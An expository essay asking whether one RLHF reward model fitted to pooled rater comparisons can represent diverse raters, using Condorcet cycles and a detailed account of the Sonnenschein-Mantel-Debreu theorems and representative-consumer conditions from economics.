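# Whether one reward function can represent many raters, and what the Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorems say about it

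## The question and the basic terms

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model to write responses that people prefer. Developers collect people's judgements of responses, fit a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgements, and train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model computes a reward function, which gives each response to a prompt one number, higher for better responses. The judgements usually come from many people who want different things. What does one function fitted to all their judgements represent?

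In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) wrote, "A single reward function cannot represent a diverse society of humans." They class this as a fundamental limitation, meaning that any solution would have to be something other than RLHF. But "represent" can mean several things, and whether one reward function can represent many raters depends on which meaning is used.

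### From a comparison to a trained model

A rater is a person who compares two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements. Someone asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the rater chose that answer. Most people would make the same choice. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, gives a harder example, in which two models each wrote a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. No fact determines which poem is better, and two careful raters can easily disagree.

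Raters often report how strongly they prefer one response to another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook by Lambert, describes five- and eight-point scales that run from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a binary signal before they train the reward model, which discards the strength of the preference. The preferred response is also not necessarily good, because the rater only judged it better than the alternative.

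Next comes pooling. Developers put the comparisons of all raters into one dataset without regard to who made them, and each record then holds a prompt q, a winner w and a loser l. To get from these records to numbers they need an assumption about how choices depend on rewards. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(x beats y, given q) = σ(r(q, x) − r(q, y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

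The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 1/2. A lead of ln 2, about 0.69, gives 2/3, twice that lead gives 4/5, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Fitting the reward model means searching for the function r under which the n recorded choices are most probable, that is, the one that maximises the average log-likelihood:

(1/n) Σᵢ log σ(r(qᵢ, wᵢ) − r(qᵢ, lᵢ))

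In practice, r is a pretrained language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. If the data contain only two responses and two thirds of the raters chose x, the maximum is where σ equals 2/3, so x's reward is ln 2 higher than the other response's.

That sum has no index for the rater. Liu and colleagues point out that the formula implicitly assumes all raters share one preference mechanism, so the probabilities are the same whoever gives the label. Under that assumption, the third of raters who chose y did so through random variation around a shared scale of quality, though they may in fact prefer y.

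Only differences in reward enter the formula, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves every probability unchanged. The data therefore determine rewards only up to a separate additive constant for each prompt, and a reward of 3.2 has no meaning on its own. The size of the differences matters, since doubling every reward would turn a predicted probability of 2/3 into 4/5. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) calls the reward "scale-free" because only differences count, but only the zero point is arbitrary.

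The last step trains the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy: a rule that assigns each possible response a probability. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty holds the policy near its starting point π₀, because a policy that drifts far can exploit the reward model's errors. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus τ · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution over responses has moved from the old one, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has an exact form:

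π*(x given q) = π₀(x given q) · e^(r(q, x)/τ) / Z(q)

Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to one, and the arbitrary constant in the reward cancels. The formula also shows how often the trained policy writes a response that only a minority prefers. Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to write x or y, and two thirds of raters prefer x. The trained policy then favours x by odds of 2^(1/τ) to 1. With τ = 1 the odds are 2 to 1, the same as the split among raters. With τ = 0.1 they are 1,024 to 1, so the policy almost never writes y, even though a third of the raters prefer it.

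Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, which rearranges the formula above so that the policy's own probabilities replace the rewards. This method fits the same pooled comparisons under the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so it raises the same question about whose preferences the result represents.

### The place of human comparisons in 2026

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists human feedback alongside answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding, and rubrics, which are written criteria that a language model grades and combines into a score. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an open model that NVIDIA trained first on checkable tasks, then with RLHF in the last reinforcement-learning stage to improve instruction following and the general quality of interaction.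 For its successor, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA trained a separate "alignment teacher" mainly by RLHF, on data that included newly collected preferences.

Other developers have moved further from fresh human labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes its rewards from an off-the-shelf reward model and adds no annotation of its own. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it dropped conventional reward models. Instead, the model being trained grades responses itself, using rubrics and only a small set of human annotations. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic still lists preference selection among its crowd workers' jobs. Lambert notes that it is unknown how much the latest models' training relies on human preferences and how much on AI-generated ones.

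Many reward models are now generative, meaning that a language model writes its verdict as text instead of outputting a single number. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), these models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones. NVIDIA trained its own on a blend of two human preference datasets and some synthetic safety data, with one correct ranking per comparison, so raters' preferences are still pooled.

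### Utility, preference order and rationalising

Economists describe what a person wants by a preference order, a ranking that covers every pair of options and allows ties. The ranking is transitive, which means that someone who likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, likes x at least as much as z. A utility function assigns a number to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers. Only the order of the numbers matters, so the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 100, 5, 0 both represent a ranking of a over b over c.

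Utilities in the Bradley-Terry model contain more information than this, because the gaps between them determine how often each option wins. For a single rater whose choices vary, a gap can be interpreted as strength of preference. Someone who picks x over y nine times in ten plausibly prefers it more strongly than someone who picks it six times in ten. This interpretation is less reliable for pooled data, because a 60% win rate can also come from people who disagree with each other but always make the same choice themselves. The gap then reflects how many people prefer x, and may have little to do with how much any of them cares.

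To rationalise a set of choices is to show that a single agent, real or hypothetical, could have made them all using one utility function. Pooled comparisons can be held to a strict or a looser standard. The strict standard requires one reward function to reproduce the observed choice frequencies through the Bradley-Terry formula. The looser standard only requires it to give the higher number to whichever response most raters chose. Pooled choices can fail both standards even when every rater chooses consistently.

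### Three consistent groups

In this example, one prompt has three responses: a is brief, b is thorough and c is cautious. The raters fall into three groups of equal size, each with its own ranking, and no rater makes mistakes.

| Ranking held by one third of raters | a or b? | b or c? | c or a? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b, then c | a | b | a |
| b, then c, then a | b | b | c |
| c, then a, then b | a | c | c |
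| Pooled result | a wins 2/3 | b wins 2/3 | c wins 2/3 |

This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who studied it in voting. No reward function can meet the looser standard here, because it would need r(a) > r(b), r(b) > r(c) and r(c) > r(a), and the first two inequalities imply r(a) > r(c). No reward function can meet the strict standard either. A win rate of 2/3 requires a gap of ln 2, so r(a) − r(b), r(b) − r(c) and r(c) − r(a) would each have to equal ln 2, but these differences always add up to zero, not 3 ln 2.

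A single person can also have cyclic preferences. Raheja and Pochhi's explanation is that different attributes dominate different comparisons, so someone might judge one pair on accuracy and the next on tone. Here no individual has cyclic preferences, and the cycle appears only when the raters' preferences are combined. A cycle in pooled data is therefore no evidence that the raters were confused.

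Software for fitting reward models will still return an answer. If raters compare each pair equally often, the standard Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda score, which is the share of comparisons each option wins. Here a, b and c each win half, so they get the same reward. The fitted model therefore predicts an even split on every pair, but the raters split two to one. Collecting more comparisons from the same people would not narrow the gap.

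### Four questions about one reward function

In the narrowest sense, one reward function represents many raters if it can reproduce their pooled choices. The three groups show that this is sometimes impossible. For a single pair of responses, it is always possible as long as each response wins at least once, because some gap in reward matches any such split. So disagreement alone does not rule out a perfect fit, but some patterns of disagreement do.

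A reward function that reproduces raters' choices may still serve those raters poorly. Casper and colleagues give an example with a single evaluator that also applies to a group. Suppose option A is worth 1 to every rater, while option B is worth 10 to 40% of raters and nothing to the rest. A wins 60% of the comparisons, and a reward function can match that rate exactly by scoring A about 0.41 higher than B. Because the comparisons don't record how strongly raters prefer an option, training then pushes the policy towards A, even though B is worth 4 on average and A only 1.

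The fitted reward function also depends on which pairs are compared and who the raters are. Suppose that developers had asked the three groups only about a against b and b against c. One reward function fits those answers perfectly, with a gap of ln 2 between the rewards in each pair, and it predicts that a beats c in four fifths of comparisons. When the same raters compare a with c, however, a wins only one third of the time. Now suppose that developers ask about all three pairs, so that the fit gives the responses equal rewards. If the raters who rank c first then leave the pool, the new fit puts b on top and c at the bottom, though none of the remaining raters has changed their mind.

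The remaining question is whether we can learn from the data what individuals want, or at least what they want on average. Statisticians say a quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Suppose every rater in one population picks x two times out of three, while in another population two thirds of raters always pick x and one third never do. With one answer from each person, the pooled data from the two populations are identical. The agreement rates that Casper and colleagues collect from three well-known RLHF projects, between 63% and 77%, could likewise reflect either carelessness or real differences between raters. Liu and colleagues see an earlier difficulty in deciding what to estimate: an average utility, a utility for each subgroup or each person, or some aggregate that is robust to disagreement.

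Economists met all four questions when studying markets. Casper and colleagues note that RLHF has its roots in revealed preference theory, the branch of economics that infers people's goals from their behaviour. Market data often show only totals, such as how much bread a whole town buys at each price. Economists have long been tempted to treat these totals as the choices of a representative agent, an imagined person whose choices equal the group's combined choices. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that the summed demand of rational consumers need not look like the demand of any rational consumer. Critics of the representative agent added that even one who fits the totals can misrepresent everyone's welfare. The parallel with raters is imperfect, because shoppers divide goods among themselves and spend within budgets, whereas raters face no prices and judge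 the behaviour of one model that everybody receives.

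## What the Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorems prove

The theorems concern an exchange economy, a model market in which people trade goods they own but produce nothing. *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium* (Debreu, 1975) describes one with n goods, a finite number of consumers and a price list p that gives every good a positive price. Each consumer starts with an endowment, a stock of each good, and her wealth is the value of that stock at prices p. She chooses the bundle of goods she likes best among those she can afford.

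Her excess demand is that bundle minus her endowment, so positive entries are purchases and negative entries are sales. If an apple and a loaf of bread cost the same, and someone who owns ten apples and no bread wants six apples and four loaves, her excess demand is (−4, 4). The market's excess demand, Z(p), is the sum over all consumers. The market is in equilibrium when every entry of Z(p) is zero, because purchases of each good then equal sales.

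The market's excess demand, Z, inherits three properties from the individual consumers' excess demands. It is continuous, so small price changes cause small changes in excess demand. It is homogeneous of degree zero, which means that doubling every price leaves excess demand unchanged, since wealth doubles too. It also satisfies Walras's law, p · Z(p) = 0, which means that multiplying the excess demand for each good by its price and adding up the results gives zero. This holds because each consumer spends all her wealth, so the value of what she buys equals the value of what she sells, and the differences still add up to zero across all consumers.

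A single rational consumer must meet further conditions. Under the best known of these, the weak axiom of revealed preference, a consumer who chooses x when y is affordable never chooses y when x is affordable. Must the market as a whole meet any such condition?

### From a conjecture to a theorem

Sonnenschein (1972) gave two partial answers in *Market Excess Demand Functions*. Within some region of prices, any polynomial can be the excess demand for one chosen good. And at any single set of prices, excess demands and their rates of change can take any values consistent with Walras's law. So even if everyone in the market is rational, demand for a good could either rise or fall when its price goes up a little.

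Sonnenschein (1973) posed the general question in the title of his paper, *Do Walras' identity and continuity characterize the class of community excess demand functions?* The conjectured answer was yes. Mantel (1975) describes the conjecture in *Implications of Microeconomic Theory for Community Excess Demand Functions* as the claim that Walras's law is the only significant restriction the theory imposes.

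The proof came in stages, as Tohmé (2006) describes in *Rolf Mantel and the Computability of General Equilibria*. Sonnenschein could split any polynomial with the right properties into the demands of rational consumers, but higher-degree polynomials required more consumers. In 1974 Mantel replaced polynomials with a much larger class of smooth functions and needed at most 2n consumers. He started with n consumers with preferences of a standard textbook form, subtracted their excess demands from the target function, and showed that n more consumers could account for the remainder. Later that year, Debreu's *Excess demand functions* (1974) covered all continuous functions with only n consumers.

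Debreu's theorem, in the form that Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, gives, is this. Take any function f that assigns a list of n quantities to each price list, is continuous and homogeneous of degree zero, and satisfies Walras's law. Take any ε > 0, however small. Then there is an economy of n consumers whose total excess demand equals f(p) at every price list whose prices all exceed ε. Every one of these consumers is respectable by textbook standards. Each has a positive endowment, prefers more to less, and likes a mixture of two equally good bundles better than either one. (To make the threshold ε meaningful, one first fixes the scale of prices, for instance by giving every price list length one, so that the squares of the prices add up to 1.)

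A graduate textbook by Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green sums up the result as "anything goes", and Donald Saari later extended the idea to voting. Mantel had mixed feelings about the result. He had built a computer planning model for the Argentine government in 1971 and hoped to compute equilibria without the fixed-point theorems used to prove that they exist. Hirofumi Uzawa had shown in 1962 that if every function with the three properties has an equilibrium, then Brouwer's fixed-point theorem follows. Real consumers might still have generated only some easier subset of those functions, but Debreu's theorem ruled that out, and Mantel concluded that the method he wanted does not exist.

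### Why the theorem is true

The heart of the proof is one line of algebra. Use prices of length one, and write eᵢ for one unit of good i and nothing else. Then

f(p) = Σᵢ [fᵢ(p) + t(p)pᵢ] (eᵢ − pᵢp)

Each term in the sum will be one consumer's excess demand. The vector eᵢ − pᵢp is a trade in which the consumer buys one unit of good i and pays with pᵢ copies of a bundle that contains p₁ units of good 1, p₂ units of good 2 and so on. The bundle costs p · p = 1, so the payment is worth pᵢ, the price of one unit of good i. The trade and any multiple of it therefore have zero net cost.

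We can check the formula by multiplying out the two parts of the bracket separately. The fᵢ(p) parts add up to f(p) − (p · f(p))p, which equals f(p) because Walras's law makes the second term zero. The t(p)pᵢ parts add up to t(p)(p − (p · p)p), which is zero because p has length one. So t(p) does not affect the total, and we can choose it large enough to make every bracket positive.

Suppose two goods have prices (0.6, 0.8) and the target is f(p) = (−4, 3), which satisfies Walras's law because −2.4 + 2.4 = 0. The two basic trades are (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). With t = 10, the brackets are −4 + 6 = 2 and 3 + 8 = 11. One consumer trades 2 × (0.64, −0.48) = (1.28, −0.96) and the other trades 11 × (−0.48, 0.36) = (−5.28, 3.96). Their trades add up to the target, (−4, 3).

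It remains to show that each consumer is rational. Consumer i always trades some positive multiple of eᵢ − pᵢp. Compare her choice at prices p with her choice at different prices q, also of length one. Her choice at q is affordable at p if it costs no more than zero there. Since the positive bracket cannot change the sign, this means

p · (eᵢ − qᵢq) = pᵢ − qᵢ(p · q) ≤ 0

For two different price lists of length one, p · q is less than 1, so the inequality implies pᵢ < qᵢ. Whenever consumer i reveals a preference for her choice at p over her choice at q, good i therefore has a lower price in p than in q. In effect, she ranks price lists only by the price of good i, and prefers it lower. Her revealed preferences can't form a cycle, because the price of good i would have to keep rising and still end where it began. She therefore satisfies the weak axiom and also the strong axiom, which rules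 out cycles of any length.

A utility function still has to reproduce her choices at infinitely many price lists. Geanakoplos (1984) worked out such functions in *Utility functions for Debreu's 'excess demands'*. Castro and Gothen (2025) prove a more general version of the key step in *Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite in number*. They show that multiplying one rational consumer's excess demand by a positive function of prices that stays within fixed bounds gives the excess demand of another rational consumer.

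The condition on ε bounds t(p). To keep the bracket positive, t(p) must exceed −fᵢ(p)/pᵢ, which can grow without limit as pᵢ approaches zero. If it did, the trades would also grow without limit, and no finite endowment could cover the sales.

Very different populations can produce the same market totals, so Debreu's n consumers are only one possibility. In *Individual Excess Demands*, Chiappori and Ekeland give a short proof that starts from the indirect utility function, which records how well off a consumer is at each price list. They show that almost any n such functions can produce the totals, provided that the consumers' desired trades point in enough different directions for positive multiples of them to add up to any trade of zero cost. They also find that even one consumer's excess demand doesn't determine her utility function, because a continuum of utility functions can produce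 it.

The result requires at least as many consumers as goods. With n goods, trades of zero cost fill a space of n − 1 dimensions, and reaching every point in that space by adding positive multiples of fixed directions takes at least n directions. With two goods, the space is a line, and the market needs one consumer trading in each direction. If there are fewer consumers than goods, total excess demand must still satisfy some restrictions. Goods can outnumber consumers more easily than it might seem, because Debreu counts the same physical good at another date, in another place or after another event as a different good.

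### How a group breaks the weak axiom

A group can violate the weak axiom with only two people and two goods. Ada and Ben each have 6 to spend on bread and milk. The table gives their purchases as (bread, milk).

| | Bread costs 1, milk costs 2 | Bread costs 2, milk costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ada buys | (1, 2.5) | (1.9, 2.2) |
| Ben buys | (2.2, 1.9) | (2.5, 1) |
| Together they buy | (3.2, 4.4) | (4.4, 3.2) |
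| Cost of that total | 12 | 12 |
| Cost of the other column's total | 10.8 | 10.8 |

Ada's choices are consistent. When milk is cheap, she buys (1.9, 2.2) even though she could afford her other purchase, which would cost 4.5, so she evidently prefers (1.9, 2.2). When milk is expensive, (1.9, 2.2) would cost 6.3, which she can't afford. Ben's choices are the same with the two goods swapped. He prefers (2.2, 1.9) and buys (2.5, 1) only when (2.2, 1.9) would cost 6.3.

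No utility function that values more of each good can explain the pair's total purchases, however. The pair spends 12 in each situation, when the total from the other situation would have cost only 10.8. A single shopper making these purchases would have chosen (3.2, 4.4) over (4.4, 3.2) in the first situation and the reverse in the second.

The example also fits an exchange economy. If Ada and Ben each own two loaves and two units of milk, each has wealth 6 at both price lists. When bread costs half as much as milk, together they want 0.8 fewer loaves than they own. When it costs twice as much as milk, they want 0.4 more. If demand is continuous, at some price ratio in between they want exactly what they own, and that is an equilibrium. At least one such equilibrium is unlikely to last, because a slightly higher bread price creates a shortage of bread, and a market that raises the prices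 of scarce goods would push the price up further.

There must be other equilibria. Suppose people want more and more of a good as its price approaches zero. Then bread is scarce when it is almost free and in surplus when it costs half as much as milk, so demand equals supply at some price in between. The same reasoning with milk almost free gives another equilibrium, where bread costs more than twice as much as milk. This economy of two rational consumers therefore has at least three equilibria.

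An economy with only one textbook consumer would have a single, stable equilibrium. Kirman argues that macroeconomists adopted the representative agent to get this result, because the rationality of individuals does not guarantee it. With three or more goods, stability can fail even when the equilibrium is unique. Buchner (2026), in *Critical Mathematical Economics and Progressive Computer Science*, describes a market whose prices settle into a permanent cycle around their only equilibrium. By Debreu's theorem, a group of textbook consumers can generate that market.

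### Whether the consumers have to be strange

Ada and Ben are peculiar shoppers, since both buy more bread when bread is dear and milk is cheap. With fixed incomes, a group can't violate the weak axiom without someone like them. Let the group spend M in total at both price lists, buying X at prices p and Y at prices q. A violation means that p · Y and q · X are both at most M, so

(p − q) · (X − Y) = 2M − p · Y − q · X ≥ 0

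The left side is a sum over consumers, so the same product is zero or positive for at least one of them. On balance, that person's purchases do not move in the opposite direction to prices. The consumers in Debreu's proof look odd as well, because each is a net buyer of one particular good at every price. A sceptic could hope that ordinary preferences would restrict how aggregate demand behaves.

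Mantel (1976), in *Homothetic preferences and community excess demand functions*, examined homothetic preferences, under which a person who becomes richer buys the same goods in the same proportions. Kirman reports that the market's excess demand is still arbitrary. This is because prices also determine how much each person's endowment is worth.

Suppose one farmer owns ten loaves of bread and always consumes two loaves with each unit of milk. Another owns ten units of milk and always consumes two units of milk with each loaf. When a loaf costs 2 and a unit of milk costs 1, the bread farmer has 20 to spend and consumes 8 loaves and 4 units of milk. The milk farmer has 10 to spend and consumes 2.5 loaves and 5 units of milk. Together they consume 10.5 loaves and 9 units of milk. When the prices are reversed, they consume 9 loaves and 10.5 units of milk. At either set of prices, the total they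 choose costs 30 and the other total would cost 28.5. They therefore choose each total when they could afford the other, which violates the weak axiom. This happens because a higher bread price makes the farmer who prefers bread richer, which shifts total demand towards bread.

In 1986 Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved that fixing the distribution of wealth does not restrict excess demand beyond the three properties either, even if everyone has the same preferences. *Three Lectures on the Walrasian Hypotheses for Exchange Economies* (Brown 1997) states the theorem. For any n different positive shares of total wealth, any function f with the three properties, and any closed and bounded set of positive prices, there is an economy of n consumers with identical preferences and those shares whose excess demand equals f on that set. The shares can be as close together as one likes, provided no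 two are equal, so three consumers could have 33.2%, 33.3% and 33.5% of the wealth.

This works because people with the same preferences but different wealth can buy different things. If the shares are nearly equal, the common preferences may have to change sharply over a narrow range of wealth. Real preferences may not do this, but the definition of rationality doesn't exclude preferences that do. Neither homothetic preferences nor fixed wealth shares are enough alone to yield a representative consumer, but Brown points out that the two together are, by a theorem of Eisenberg.

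The theorem is harder to prove for market demand, where consumers have fixed money incomes instead of endowments, than for excess demand. Someone who trades from an endowment can double all her purchases and sales and still break even, and Debreu's proof relies on this when it multiplies each trade by a positive factor. A shopper with a fixed income has to spend exactly that income, so the factor can't be chosen freely. Chiappori and Ekeland reduced the problem to a system of nonlinear partial differential equations. In 1999 they solved it for functions that equal a power series near each point, but only for prices near a given price list. They left open whether the result holds for all smooth functions, or across all prices at once.

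### Prices near zero

Yves Balasko objected in 1986 that Debreu's theorem leaves out prices close to zero, where economists know something about demand. For example, the function that is zero at every price list satisfies all three properties, so some economy is in equilibrium at every price list with all prices above ε. No economy can be in equilibrium at all positive prices. Castro and Gothen prove that as one price falls to zero and the others stay fixed, excess demand for that good grows without limit, while excess demand for every other good stays bounded. The theorem therefore does not extend to all positive prices without further conditions.

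Kirman thought that this did not materially affect the argument, and a later version of the theorem by Andreu Mas-Colell supports that view. In Buchner's account, Mas-Colell takes a smooth function that already behaves properly near zero prices and shows that some economy matches it at all prices above ε and has no equilibria except the function's. The behaviour near zero does imply a counting rule. Outside exceptional cases, each equilibrium has an index of plus or minus one and the indices add up to one, so the number of equilibria is odd. Ada and Ben's economy, with three equilibria, satisfies this rule, as would an economy with 301.

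Castro and Gothen add that the number of equilibria is almost always finite, so an economy with an unbroken range of equilibria is exceptional. Within any open set of economies, those with finitely many equilibria form an open and dense subset. This means that every economy in the set has one with finitely many equilibria arbitrarily close to it, and that small changes to that one keep the number finite. Earlier results of this kind covered only prices bounded away from zero, while this one covers all positive prices.

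Castro and Gothen also recover part of the original theorem on this larger domain. Each of their consumers owns a single good, sells some of it and buys all the others, whereas Debreu's consumers each buy one good and sell the rest. By multiplying these trades by positive functions of prices, Castro and Gothen can produce every function close enough to a particular starting function. They leave open whether the excess demands of all economies form an open set. Even when the number of equilibria is finite, it can be large, and the result does not guarantee that any of them is stable.

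### What becomes testable when incomes are known

Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that market data can contradict the assumption that consumers are rational, even though almost any total is possible under the theorem. The theorem keeps endowments fixed and lets only prices vary. Brown and Matzkin considered data in which both vary, and in which an observer knows the prices, the total purchases and each person's income on several occasions, but not who bought what.

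Such an observer could reject the following case. Cara has 6 to spend and Dan has 15 on each of two occasions. When bread costs 2 and milk costs 1, together they buy ten loaves and one unit of milk. When bread costs 1 and milk costs 2, they buy one loaf and ten units of milk. On the first occasion Cara can buy at most one unit of milk, so to spend her 6 she must buy between 2.5 and 3 loaves. That purchase would cost at most 4.5 at the second occasion's prices. By symmetry, her second purchase would cost at most 4.5 at the first occasion's prices. However she and Dan divided the goods, Cara could afford both purchases each time but switched from one to the other, which violates the weak axiom.

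If the observer doesn't know the incomes, the same totals no longer provide a refutation. Cara may have had all 21 on the first occasion and Dan all of it on the second. Each would then have made only one purchase, so neither person's choices could be inconsistent.

Brown explains how the general argument works. It begins with a theorem of Sydney Afriat from 1967 about a single consumer. Suppose that on occasion j she buys xⱼ at prices pⱼ. Some utility function rationalises her purchases if and only if there are numbers Uⱼ and positive numbers λⱼ such that, for every pair of occasions i and j,

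Uᵢ − Uⱼ ≤ λⱼ pⱼ · (xᵢ − xⱼ)

Uⱼ is her utility on occasion j, and λⱼ is the extra utility that a little more income would have given her. If her purchases are known, Afriat's inequalities are linear in the unknowns, and a computer can check them quickly. For a whole market, each consumer's purchases are unknown too. Brown and Matzkin write down Afriat's inequalities and a budget for each consumer, and require that individual purchases add up to the observed totals. The system is no longer linear, because the unknown λⱼ multiply unknown purchases, but it is still polynomial.

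A theorem of Tarski and Seidenberg guarantees that one can eliminate the unknowns from any such system and obtain conditions on the observed quantities alone. For example, the quadratic equation ax² + bx + c = 0, with a not zero, has a real solution x exactly when b² − 4ac ≥ 0, a condition that doesn't involve x. For the market, the conditions could be satisfied by no data, all data, or only some data. Some data satisfy them because equilibria exist, but data from a case like Cara and Dan's don't. The assumption is therefore testable, and Brown and Matzkin could prove this without carrying out the elimination.

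The time needed to carry it out can grow doubly exponentially in the worst case. For two observations, Brown and Matzkin derived the conditions explicitly and named them the weak axiom of revealed equilibrium. With three or more observations, the model is refuted if any pair violates these conditions, but data in which every pair satisfies them may still be impossible for rational consumers to produce.

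The test requires individual incomes, so someone who has only totals can't use it. It also can't show whether markets are stable. Brown and Chris Shannon studied economies with fixed wealth shares and found that whenever a finite set of observations fits an economy of rational consumers, it also fits one in which every observed equilibrium is locally unique and stable. No finite record of prices, incomes and totals could therefore show that the equilibria in it were unstable.

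## When a group does behave like one consumer

Rational consumers can generate almost any market excess demand, so a group behaves like a single consumer only under additional conditions. Economists have found several that are sufficient. Under the strictest, the group has the same representative consumer however its income is divided. Under looser conditions, it has a representative only for one particular way of dividing income, or has none but keeps some of the regularities of a single consumer's demand. In most of this work, consumers have money incomes instead of endowments, and the representative spends the group's total income.

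### One demand function for every distribution of income

Suppose that a single function D gives the group's total purchases at prices p, however the members divide their income:

D(p, y₁ + … + yₘ) = D₁(p, y₁) + … + Dₘ(p, yₘ)

Here yᵢ is consumer i's income and Dᵢ is her demand. The equation must hold for every list of incomes. Moving one euro from Finn to Ella doesn't change total income, so it can't change total purchases. Ella's purchases of each good must therefore rise by exactly as much as Finn's fall. This must hold whatever Ella's income was before, so an extra euro must always have the same effect on her purchases.

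An Engel curve shows how much of a good someone buys at each level of income, at fixed prices. The equation requires everyone's Engel curves to be straight lines, and the lines for any one good to be parallel across people. For example, with an income of y euros, Ella might buy 2 + 0.1y loaves of bread and Finn 5 + 0.1y. Together they buy 7 loaves plus a tenth of a loaf for each euro of their combined income, however it is divided between them. If Ella's slope were 0.2 instead, moving ten euros from Finn to her would raise their total by one loaf.

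Giovanni Antonelli published this condition in 1886 and William Gorman in 1953. In Gorman's version, the highest utility that consumer i can reach with income y is (y − aᵢ(p)) / b(p). The term aᵢ(p) may differ between people, and economists often interpret it as the cost of subsistence. The term b(p), the cost of each further unit of utility, must be the same for everyone. Such preferences usually make sense only over a limited range of incomes, since Ella can't buy two loaves with no money. *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (Jackson and Yariv, 2018) summarises Gorman's later work as showing that preferences essentially have to be either identical and homothetic or quasi-linear, with all extra income going to one good.

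In return, prices and total income are enough to predict total purchases, and the representative's preferences can serve as a measure of social welfare. Real households do not seem to meet the condition. Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2013), in *Gorman revisited*, tested it on 342 Spanish couples, using five quarters of purchases in 15 categories of nondurable goods. Individually, 326 of the couples passed Afriat's test of rationality. In these data, any household that passes is also consistent with a utility function of Gorman's form, because relative prices kept changing, so the survey never shows the same household at two incomes under the same relative prices. The group test adds only the requirement that λⱼ in Afriat's inequalities, the extra utility from a little more income, be the same for every household in a given quarter.

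The 326 couples failed that test as a single group. Cherchye and colleagues then sorted them by age, schooling, household size and number of children. This gave 34 groups with more than one household, and every one of them failed too. Finally, they used an algorithm to look for the smallest number of groups the couples could be split into so that every group passed. That number was between 90 and 103, or fewer than four households per group on average, so a few representative consumers would not have been enough for this sample.

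### Fixed shares of income

Edmund Eisenberg proved in 1961 that people with different preferences can have a representative if their preferences are homothetic and each person always receives the same share of total income. The bread farmer and the milk farmer of the previous section met only the first condition. Their incomes came from their crops, so their shares changed with prices, and their combined purchases violated the weak axiom.

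The violation disappears if each farmer has a fixed income of 15 instead. The first still consumes two loaves with each unit of milk, and the second two units of milk with each loaf. When bread costs 2 and milk costs 1, together they buy 9.75 loaves and 10.5 units of milk. When the prices are reversed, they buy 10.5 loaves and 9.75 units of milk. In both cases, the total they buy costs 30 and the other total would cost 30.75, so they can't afford the other.

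Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, give a simple way to find the representative. They describe each consumer by an expenditure function E(p), the least money she needs at prices p to obtain one unit of utility. With homothetic preferences, we can choose the units so that twice the money buys twice the utility. If the price of bread rises by 1% and her cost of living rises by 0.3%, she must be spending 30% of her income on bread. In general, the share she spends on a good is the rate at which ln E rises with the logarithm of that good's price. Her demand is therefore

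D(p, y) = y · ∇ ln E(p)

where ∇ collects the rates of change with respect to each price. Let βₖ be consumer k's share of the total income Y. Adding up everyone's demand gives

Σₖ βₖY · ∇ ln Eₖ(p) = Y · ∇ [Σₖ βₖ ln Eₖ(p)]

The right-hand side is the demand of one consumer with income Y, whose log expenditure function is the income-weighted average of the individual ones:

ln E(p) = Σₖ βₖ ln Eₖ(p)

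This average always describes a possible consumer, because an expenditure function has to be concave in prices and to double when all prices double. A weighted geometric mean of such functions has the same properties.

The calculation is easiest for Cobb-Douglas preferences, under which a person spends a fixed fraction of her income on each good whatever the prices. If she spends a fraction α on bread and the rest on milk, then ln E = α ln p₁ + (1 − α) ln p₂, where p₁ is the price of bread and p₂ the price of milk. Averaging these functions averages the αs. Suppose Ella spends 0.2 of her income on bread and Finn spends 0.8 of his. If their incomes are equal, the representative's α is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. If Ella has 75% of the income, it is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35.

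A representative exists in both cases, but with different preferences. An economist who fitted one while incomes were equal would predict that half of all spending goes to bread. If Ella's share of income then rose to three quarters, the true figure would be 35%, even though neither person's tastes had changed. Gorman's condition rules out this kind of error, but Eisenberg's does not.

The representative may also be a different kind of consumer from the people in the group. Suppose one person wants only bread and another wants only milk. Each spends everything on one good, so the group's spending shares never change, and its representative has Cobb-Douglas preferences. The representative is willing to substitute between bread and milk, although neither person is. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev show that a family of preferences contains all its own representatives exactly when the corresponding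 set of log expenditure functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The Cobb-Douglas family meets this condition, but the family of consumers who want goods in fixed proportions, like the two farmers, does not.

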